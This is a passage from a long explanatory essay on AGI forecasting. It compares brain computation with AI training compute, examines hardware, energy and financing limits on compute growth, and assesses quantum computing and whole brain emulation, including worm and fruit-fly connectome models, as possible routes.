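Even at the top of Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain's computation, one training run has already used more arithmetic than a person's brain does in 30 years, and it did not produce AGI. So unless the brain needs far more arithmetic than he thinks, a shortage of it no longer explains the gap between AI and people.

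This doesn't show that software can use the arithmetic as well as a brain does. Carlsmith says that even if his best guesses are right, systems as capable as the brain won't necessarily come soon. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. We don't know how much training a machine would need to learn what a person learns in 30 years, and we can't work it out from the brain's own total.

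Recent models also show that ability is only loosely related to compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was probably using more compute to find better methods.

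### Memory, dendrites, energy and evolution

FLOP/s measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. A chip that can't store the information it needs, or fetch it quickly, will sit idle, and Carlsmith says arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

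Even at one byte per synapse, a brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips. If Colossus 2 has 80 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent, it could store roughly 120 to 1,200 brains rather than 3 million. Equating one chip with one brain is therefore misleading, but the largest data centres still have enough memory for many brains.

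AI companies can also save memory by running many copies of a model from one stored set of weights. That saving would shrink if each copy learned from its own experience by changing its weights, as some researchers think AGI must.

Computation inside dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, could raise the estimate much further. Carlsmith's main range already covers some models of it. But in 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and a whole brain of such networks would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Thirty years at that rate would take 2,000 times as much arithmetic as Grok 4's training. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would close that gap in a little under five years, around 2030. The estimate is probably too high, though, because a simpler program might imitate a neuron just as well.

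The largest data centres draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much power as 50 million brains, mainly because they hold so many chips. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives the H100's power as 700 watts, so 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate for the brain, takes about 350 watts, or 17 times what a brain uses. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, it is about 1,750 times as efficient as the chip, and if it does 10^13, the chip is more efficient. The paper also calculates that 1% of the world's electricity would support about 10^23 FLOP/s at today's chip efficiency, which would match 100 million brains at the central estimate. Energy could therefore limit how many human-level systems people run long before it prevented anyone from building one.

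Evolution casts more doubt on the lifetime comparison. A baby inherits a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a developer starts with random weights. Counting only the 30 years therefore leaves out the computation needed to find the brain's design. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, far too little to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses, so much of what an adult knows must come from learning. But finding instructions even as short as the genome can take an enormous search.

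Developers don't have to search blindly as evolution did, and their models can learn from what people have already written. But nobody knows how much of evolution's search developers would have to repeat. This uncertainty affects any forecast that uses the brain's computation to help estimate how much computation training would need, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which *Draft report on AI timelines* summarizes.

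### Whether training compute can keep growing

If present hardware is not enough, it matters how fast developers can get more. Training compute, the total FLOP spent on making a model, has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys in chips rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, most of it from higher spending.

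The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs need double the share of new chips each year. A leading company can manage this for a while by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share doubled each year from 12.5%, it would reach 100% in three years. Companies can also move chips from serving customers to training, but unless chip production speeds up, growth in the largest runs will probably slow before 2030.

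The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic. It cites an estimate that chip production could allow a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while current growth would require one only 10,000 times the size. But a 10,000-fold rise over seven years is less than fourfold a year. At fivefold a year, the increase would be about 78,000-fold, close to the estimated limit.

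Developers have also increased training compute by letting runs last longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and if runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow after 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips or by spreading a run over several sites.

The power available at a single site is still rising, but its growth may be slowing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. The record had been doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months.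 A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so an unexpected larger site is unlikely before then. But about one in five of Epoch's power estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, and errors of that size could exaggerate or hide much of the slowdown.

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that, on current trends, the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is about half a percent of the world's electricity, but delivering that much to a few sites by then would be harder than generating it.

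Memory chips and packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, are scarcer than processors. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. AI companies can still take processor capacity from makers of phones and laptops, but to get more memory and packaging they need new factories, which take years to build.

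Prices already suggest a shortage of AI chips. Wiblin reported in July that renting an H100 chip cost 50% more than in December, though the price of computing had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade. He also says the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year.

It is harder to say whether money will run out. According to Quartz (2026), capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, with $600–700 billion projected for 2026. This spending is growing fast, but much more slowly than training costs, which rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion in 2026, one in 2030 would cost $150 billion.

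Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's building plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and puts the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, in its introduction to a panel of executives from three companies that rent out or finance computing power. Both may be right, since investors could be willing to fund Anthropic but hesitate to fund smaller firms. But at that price, the sites for a 16-gigawatt run would cost up to $800 billion, more than the four cloud companies planned to spend on everything in 2026.

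### Better algorithms

Developers can also make progress without more chips, by finding methods that reach the same result with less computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that such improvements reduce the training compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10^27 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after four years. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, these improvements have the same effect as multiplying compute by 17.5 each year.

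Other measures of efficiency give very different numbers. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain some of the fall. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes an ability cheap to use, but only after someone has paid to create it in the large model. The fall in running costs is therefore weak evidence of how fast the cost of creating a new ability is falling. The figure of 3.5 is more relevant to forecasting when AGI will first exist, but it is a rough estimate from a simple model.

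### How a slowdown would move a date

The same model shows what happens if compute grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that researchers improve algorithms mainly by running experiments, so efficiency depends on compute as well. This gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experimental compute)

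where γ and *r* are constants and growth is on a logarithmic scale. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon.

Suppose training and experimental compute have both been growing fivefold a year and slow to 2.5-fold, the growth rate of chip sales. On a logarithmic scale, growth falls to 57% of its old rate, so a horizon that doubled every four months would double every seven. An event ten doublings away would have arrived in 40 months. If the slowdown begins after five doublings, the other five take 35 months instead of 20, and the event arrives 15 months late. An event five doublings away would still arrive on time. A slowdown in the late 2020s would therefore barely affect forecasts for 2027 or 2028, but could add years to later ones.

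In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the old trend, models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later. These estimates assume that the horizon doubled every seven months before the slowdown. It has since grown faster, and if that continues, models could reach the one-month 50% horizon before the slowdown begins.

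A test of the model compared different sizes of language model within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As predicted, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

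The assumption about experiments matters more because it rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms quickly without more chips. Many forecasts of AGI in the next few years depend on that loop. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress had probably doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Anthropic may have increased its experimental compute instead, which would fit the model. But if AI assistance caused most of the change, as METR guesses, a shortage of chips would delay AGI by less than these calculations imply.

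## Whether quantum computing could change the date

Quantum computers come up in arguments about AGI partly because they might keep a shortage of ordinary chips from delaying it. Some people also think the human mind depends on quantum effects. If so, ordinary computers might never match it, and most forecasts would be too early.

### Qubits, errors and error correction

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of both, with a number called an amplitude for each. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2^*n* amplitudes, which for 300 qubits is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits gives only *n* ordinary bits, not the amplitudes, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. A quantum computer therefore helps only when someone finds operations that make the amplitudes of wrong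 answers cancel and those of right answers grow. People know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem, so a quantum computer can't in general try every answer at once and report the best.

Heat, stray fields and imprecise control all disturb qubits. Engineers protect the information by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares groups of physical qubits, which exposes errors without revealing what the logical qubit holds, and an ordinary program called a decoder works out what went wrong. The extra qubits bring extra errors, so the method pays only if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold *p*_th. The logical error rate is then roughly proportional to

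(*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *d*, the distance, measures the size of the code. A code of distance 3 corrects any single error, distance 5 any two, and distance 7 any three.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested all three sizes on Helios, a Quantinuum computer that uses charged atoms as qubits. Logical errors fell from 550 per million rounds of checking at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, about twelvefold at each step. The distance 7 figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million.

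Quantinuum (2026) calls this a world record, 100 times better than the best published result on any other type of hardware. It counts 37 physical qubits per logical qubit at the largest size, but the experiment used 73, because checking for errors needs qubits too. The company's projection for larger machines may also leave out the checking qubits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), Quantinuum expects about 30,000 physical qubits to provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. If each step in size keeps dividing errors by 12, reaching that rate takes seven more steps, to distance 21, where each logical qubit needs 331 physical qubits for storage. One hundred logical qubits would then need about 33,000 physical qubits for storage alone and about 66,000 with the checking qubits, unless the machine shares them.

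The record is also for storing information rather than calculating with it. When the researchers ran simple operations on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, they got about 70 errors per million operations. Those operations belong to a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. The harder operations that give a quantum computer its power still need testing at this accuracy.

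### Where the machines stand in late 2026

Makers of quantum computers advertise qubit counts, which are a poor guide to how long a calculation a machine can finish. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits of increasing size on machines from Google, IBM and Quantinuum, and recorded the largest that each could run with a quality score of at least 61%. Many of the paper's authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines ran the largest circuits, though they also look very slow in the same results.

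| Machine | Qubits | Operations in the largest successful circuit | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with logical qubits | Up to 8 logical | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key | 1,399 logical | 250 million | 5,700 |

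Breaking RSA encryption, which means factoring a very large number, is a standard example of a useful quantum calculation. It needs circuits about 170,000 times as large as those Helios can run. If past trends continue, better physical qubits alone would take until 2050–2070 to close that gap, so the builders depend on error correction, which currently makes Helios worse at calculating. Helios managed 40 operations with logical qubits and 1,504 without them, though the researchers chose a simple error-correcting code that doesn't show the machine at its best.

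Counts of logical qubits need similar care, because some logical qubits can detect errors but not correct them. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used 70 logical qubits to run 2,415 two-qubit operations in about 15 minutes. It said leading classical methods could not finish the same sampling task in a practical time. The circuits' structure let the researchers detect errors. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, notes that the company Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits can also detect errors but not correct them. A user who detects an error can discard the run and start again. That works for short calculations, but longer ones are less likely to finish without an error. If each operation fails once in 1,000 times, 37% of runs with 1,000 operations have no errors, compared with one in 22,000 runs with 10,000 operations.

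IBM and Quantinuum both promise a fault-tolerant machine, one that corrects errors faster than they build up, by 2029. IBM's Starling should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Even if it arrives on time, it will have about a seventh of the logical qubits needed to break RSA. Google's *Our quantum hardware* names a long-lived logical qubit as the company's next milestone. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is testing whether anyone can build a machine by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. In October, IBM reached the stage at which the agency's experts examine the hardware. That test is better evidence than a company roadmap, but a machine could pass it without being useful for AI.

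### Grover search and the break-even point

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching *N* possibilities when the right one can be recognised only by testing it. All *N* possibilities start with an amplitude of 1/√*N*. Each step flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the right one by roughly 2/√*N*. After about 0.79√*N* steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. For a million possibilities, that takes about 785 steps instead of an average of 500,000 tests. Computer scientists call this a quadratic speedup.

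Whether it saves any time depends on how fast each machine takes its steps. Suppose a classical computer does *C* steps a second and a quantum computer does *Q*. Ignoring small constants, they finish together when

*N*/*C* = √*N*/*Q*, so *N* = (*C*/*Q*)² and the time is *C*/*Q*².

If *C* = 10^15, about the speed of one modern AI chip, and *Q* = 10^4, a fairly hopeful speed for a fault-tolerant quantum computer, the quantum computer is faster only on searches of more than 10^22 steps, which take either machine more than 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The table varies these assumptions. A quartic speedup, in which the quantum computer needs only *N*^(1/4) steps, makes both thresholds far lower.

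| Classical steps a second | Quantum steps a second | Speedup | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^4 | Quadratic | 116 days |
| 10^15 | 10^6 | Quadratic | 17 minutes |
| 10^12 | 10^4 | Quadratic | 2.8 hours |
| 10^15 | 4.9 (Helios with logical qubits) | Quadratic | 1.3 million years |
| 3 × 10^21 (the largest data centre) | 10^4 | Quadratic | 950,000 years |
| 10^15 | 10^4 | Quartic | Half a second |
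| 3 × 10^21 | 10^4 | Quartic | About a minute |

Adding more quantum machines wouldn't close the gap with classical computers, because splitting a Grover search among 100 quantum machines makes it only 10 times faster than on one, while splitting a classical search among 100 computers makes it 100 times faster.

Torsten Hoefler and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), counting the arithmetic needed to test each possibility. Even with a single multiplication or addition per test, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would have to run for several months before it overtook a classical chip. The comparison assumed an optimistic quantum computer and only one classical chip, so the real prospects are worse. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had already reached the same conclusion about quadratic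 speedups, and found quartic ones much more promising. Quantum computers also need classical computing to correct their errors, and the survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) describes one case in which this decoding cancelled the whole advantage.

The case for using Grover search in AI is weaker still, because each test would take so long. A developer might want to search a language model's possible answers for the best one, which would mean running the model at every step of the search. A model with 100 billion weights does about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a quantum computer doing 10^4 operations a second would need about 230 days to produce one token. Searching for the weights themselves is also hopeless, because even 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, have 2^1000 possible settings, and Grover's method would still need about 2^500 steps. Ordinary training avoids this search by calculating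 which direction to move each weight.

### Linear algebra and the fine print

Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, so an exponential speedup in linear algebra would matter far more. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm with such a speedup, now known as HHL, for solving *N* equations in *N* unknowns, written A**x** = **b**. Classical methods need time that grows at least in proportion to *N*, while HHL's time grows with the logarithm of *N*, which is about 20 for a million equations.

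Scott Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (2015) sets out the conditions under which HHL, a quantum algorithm for solving A**x** = **b**, can deliver its speedup. The machine must load **b** into its amplitudes quickly. It must also apply A efficiently, which usually means that most entries of A are zero, and small changes in **b** must not produce huge changes in **x**. Finally, the user must need only a summary of **x**, such as an average. A million unknowns fit in the amplitudes of 20 qubits, but each measurement returns only 20 bits, so reading out the full solution would take at least about a million runs and lose the speedup. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run HHL on error-corrected qubits, which tests the machine but doesn't relax Aaronson's conditions.

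Loading data into a quantum computer is a particular problem for AI because training sets are so large. Even if the computer could load each token in a single operation, at 10^4 operations a second it would take 32 years to go through a training set of 10 trillion tokens once. Some designs avoid this with a quantum memory that can look up many records in superposition, but the ordinary processors needed to keep that memory working could often solve the original problem themselves.

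Ewin Tang exposed a further weakness in 2018, as an undergraduate. Two years earlier, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that appeared exponentially faster than any classical method. It relied on a data structure that lets the quantum computer load customers' ratings quickly. Tang showed that a classical program with the same data structure can pick out large entries by random sampling and make similar recommendations in time that also grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. Her method works because a few underlying patterns explain most of the ratings. Others soon found classical counterparts to several more quantum learning algorithms. These are often slow in practice, and a smaller quantum speedup may survive, but the exponential one came from giving only the quantum computer the convenient data structure.

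### Training quantum networks

Some researchers train a quantum circuit by adjusting its settings, as a developer adjusts a neural network's weights. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that in large, randomly initialised circuits, changing any one setting makes almost no difference to the result, and the typical effect shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. They called the regions where this happens barren plateaus. Each run gives only a random sample, so detecting an effect of one part in 1,000 takes about a million runs, and adding a few dozen qubits can make the number of runs impractical.

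Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit or choosing a good starting point. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that restrictions that provably remove the plateau often make the circuit easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, sometimes with initial data collected by a quantum machine. They didn't show this for every circuit. Classical deep learning also worked long before anyone could explain why, so a quantum circuit might still train well in practice.

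### New claims of an advantage in learning

The best recent result leaves most of these difficulties unresolved but establishes a different advantage. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some learning tasks a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory than a classical one. The machine reads one record at a time, such as a film review, rotates its qubits slightly in a way that depends on the record, and then discards the record. Over many records the rotations add up to an approximation of the lookup operation that quantum algorithms need. An algorithm that makes *q* lookups in *N* items with a total error of ε needs a number of records proportional to *Nq*²/ε.

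In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits and 10,000 to a million times less memory than the classical methods in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues' proof of the classical limits doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, but it uses specially constructed data. They left comparisons with methods tailored to each real dataset for later work. A classical computer with enough memory for all the data takes about as long as the quantum method in theory and may be faster in practice.

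That last limitation matters most for AI, because developers can already store their training text cheaply but lack fast memory for weights and enough processing power. The result also covers simple linear classifiers and methods of summarising data, not neural networks. Haimeng Zhao, who led the work, acknowledges in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that it doesn't imply any immediate use for large language models. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) tests a version of the method on matching DNA sequences. The method needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were too long for present machines.

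*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) claims an advantage for much smaller machines. Ordinary computers can often simulate a few tens of noisy qubits, so a claim at that scale has to hold up against the best classical methods before it can affect a forecast.

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using them to generate data about quantum systems, such as molecules, for training ordinary models. This could make AI much better at chemistry without bringing general ability noticeably closer. For now, AI helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. Lavasani and colleagues trained neural networks to decode errors on Helios fast enough to keep up with the machine, though their main result came from a conventional decoder, which was more accurate.

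### Whether minds need quantum effects

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding can't be computation of any kind. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A mathematician, Penrose says, can see that this statement is true, so she must be doing something no program following those rules can do. He suggested that this ability comes from an undiscovered physical process in which gravity makes a quantum superposition collapse to one definite state. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

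Most logicians reject the first step. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician can't be certain that her own reasoning is consistent. If a program described how she thinks, including her mistakes, she might be no better than the program at recognising that its Gödel statement is true.

The physical proposal has a different problem, which is that contact with warm surroundings destroys superpositions very quickly. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that this would take between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds in the brain, depending on the structure, while thoughts and nerve signals take a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Even the longest of his estimates is ten billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a superposition much wider than the one in their theory. They calculated 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds and suggested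 that ordered water and a surrounding gel could extend this to the times needed, though that remains speculative.

Recent experiments support parts of the proposal but haven't established its central claim. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that molecules in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. That doesn't show that neurons use the effect to compute. In the same year, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but ordinary chemistry could explain the delay. Physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that one simple version of gravitational collapse should produce, and didn't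 find it at the predicted level. Penrose's supporters say that his version needn't produce any radiation.

If brains were quantum computers of the familiar kind, ordinary computers could still simulate them, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. Penrose's claim is stronger, because it implies that even quantum computers couldn't simulate a brain. Either theory would delay AGI only if people needed the quantum process for something they do at work, and supporters of these theories haven't identified a task that people can do and ordinary computers can't. Quantum computers should excel at factoring large numbers, but people are very bad at it. Penrose's example was mathematical insight, and AI models running on ordinary chips have since solved every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That doesn't refute his argument about Gödel statements, but it makes the argument a poor guide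 to which jobs AI can do. His theory might still be right about consciousness, but none of the definitions of AGI in this comparison requires consciousness.

### How much weight to give quantum computing

For quantum computing to bring AGI forward, someone must build a large fault-tolerant machine and find an algorithm that makes it useful for training or running general AI, and AGI must not have arrived already. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the machine exists by the mid-2030s, a 5% chance of the algorithm if it does, and a 50% chance that AGI is still to come. The combined chance is 1.25%. These inputs are illustrative, but the chance of the algorithm would have to be several times higher to affect a median date. Anyone forecasting AGI before 2030 can leave quantum computing out, since the promised machines are due in 2029 and have no known use in training language models.

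News of more qubits or lower error rates should barely change that estimate, because it is mainly evidence about whether the machine will get built. The estimate would change a great deal if someone found an algorithm that trained neural networks on ordinary data with much better than a quadratic speedup, counting the time to load the data and read out the result. It would change even more if researchers tried for a few years to find a classical counterpart like Tang's and failed.

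The possibility that quantum effects in the brain will hold AI back also deserves little weight. That weight should increase if experimenters could impair a person's reasoning by disrupting superpositions in neurons without changing their chemistry, and if AI kept failing at the same kind of reasoning no matter how much computing power it had.

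## Whether brain simulation could get there first

Engineers might also reach AGI through whole brain emulation, which means running a particular human brain's structure and dynamics on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In principle, this needs no theory of intelligence, just as a person can copy out a page in a language she can't read. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap for doing it. They thought that extending existing technology could lead to emulation but did not think the same of AI, so emulation looked like the more predictable route at the time. If they were right, forecasts based only on progress in AI software could give too late a date for AGI.

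### From a brain to a program

Researchers first record the animal's neurons while it is alive, so they can test the finished model against the recordings. After it dies, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

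The researchers must then work out how each cell and synapse behaves, including how strongly a signal affects the next neuron and how that effect changes with experience. They run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body, so that it receives sensory input and its signals produce movement. Finally, they compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's, preferably in situations they did not use to build the model.

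The computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom set out 11 levels of detail, from treating whole brain regions as single components down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough.

| Level | What the program keeps track of | Estimate for a human brain in real time (FLOP/s) |
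|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and how strong each connection is | 10^18 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and electrical channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells | 10^25 |

These figures are far above Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which is an estimate for matching a brain's abilities, not copying its parts. The largest data centre, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is easily fast enough for level 4, but about three times too slow for level 5 and more than 3,000 times too slow for level 6.

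A program can imitate a brain's output without copying how the brain produces it. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call such a program a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it didn't. They also call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

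### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They spent 15 years tracing the neurons by hand, using slices from several worms. An ordinary computer can easily run a network of that size, but nobody has yet reproduced the worm on one, which suggests that a wiring diagram isn't enough.

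The best models of the worm reproduce a little of its behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also feeds information from the virtual surroundings back to the neurons, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. The model includes only 136 neurons, and its builders checked five of them against direct electrical recordings.

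The wiring diagram leaves out much of what the models need. One group stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, for 23,433 pairs in all. Signals often went where the diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation includes. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, so a diagram that combines several animals doesn't exactly match any of them.

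Researchers have also tried to learn the worm's dynamics from recordings, without using its wiring. Neural networks trained on recordings of 284 worms could predict activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings of some 8,400 worms.

The worm may make emulation look harder than it is. Most of its neurons use gradual changes in voltage rather than the sharp pulses common in larger brains, and its body bends so much that tracking its neurons was very difficult until recently. Few people have worked on brain emulation, either, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 worldwide are working on it directly.

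### A fly's brain and a virtual body

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of one female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking the software's tracing took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu, who also helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, turned the map into a working model with his colleagues. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires if the charge passes a threshold. The team set the strength of every synapse with one number, chosen so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. With nothing else adjusted, the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results.

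That is good evidence that wiring determines a lot of a fly's behaviour, but the tests mostly concerned the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, while a living brain is always active. The model also cannot learn and has no direct electrical links between neurons. It is therefore of little use for studying behaviour that depends on memory or mood, such as flies becoming more aggressive when isolated.

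In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around, looked for banana and groomed itself, beside a display of its simulated neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and controlled a body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, notes that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

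Critics soon showed why a convincing video is weak evidence. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint, released two weeks after Eon's announcement, in which a network based on a worm's connectome controlled a virtual fly's body. If training can make a worm's wiring move a fly, a fly that moves well doesn't show that its own wiring produces the movement. The FlyWire map also stops at the neck, so a virtual fly built on it needs another program to turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and that program may be responsible for much of how the fly moves.

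*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* also rejects the company's claim. Carboncopies asks researchers to agree on definitions and tests of success before anyone makes another such claim. Its criticism is especially credible because it wants emulation to succeed.

A more basic objection is that nobody could have checked whether this was an upload of the fly in the map. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, and the FlyWire team had no recordings of that fly's brain activity to compare the model with.

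A newer map makes one of these problems easier to solve. In June 2026 *Nature* published a connectome of a fly's whole nervous system, including its connections to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that local circuits throughout the nervous system work together to produce behaviour, so a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what controls the fly. Modellers can now include those circuits instead of training a substitute.

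### Mouse cortex and human-sized simulations

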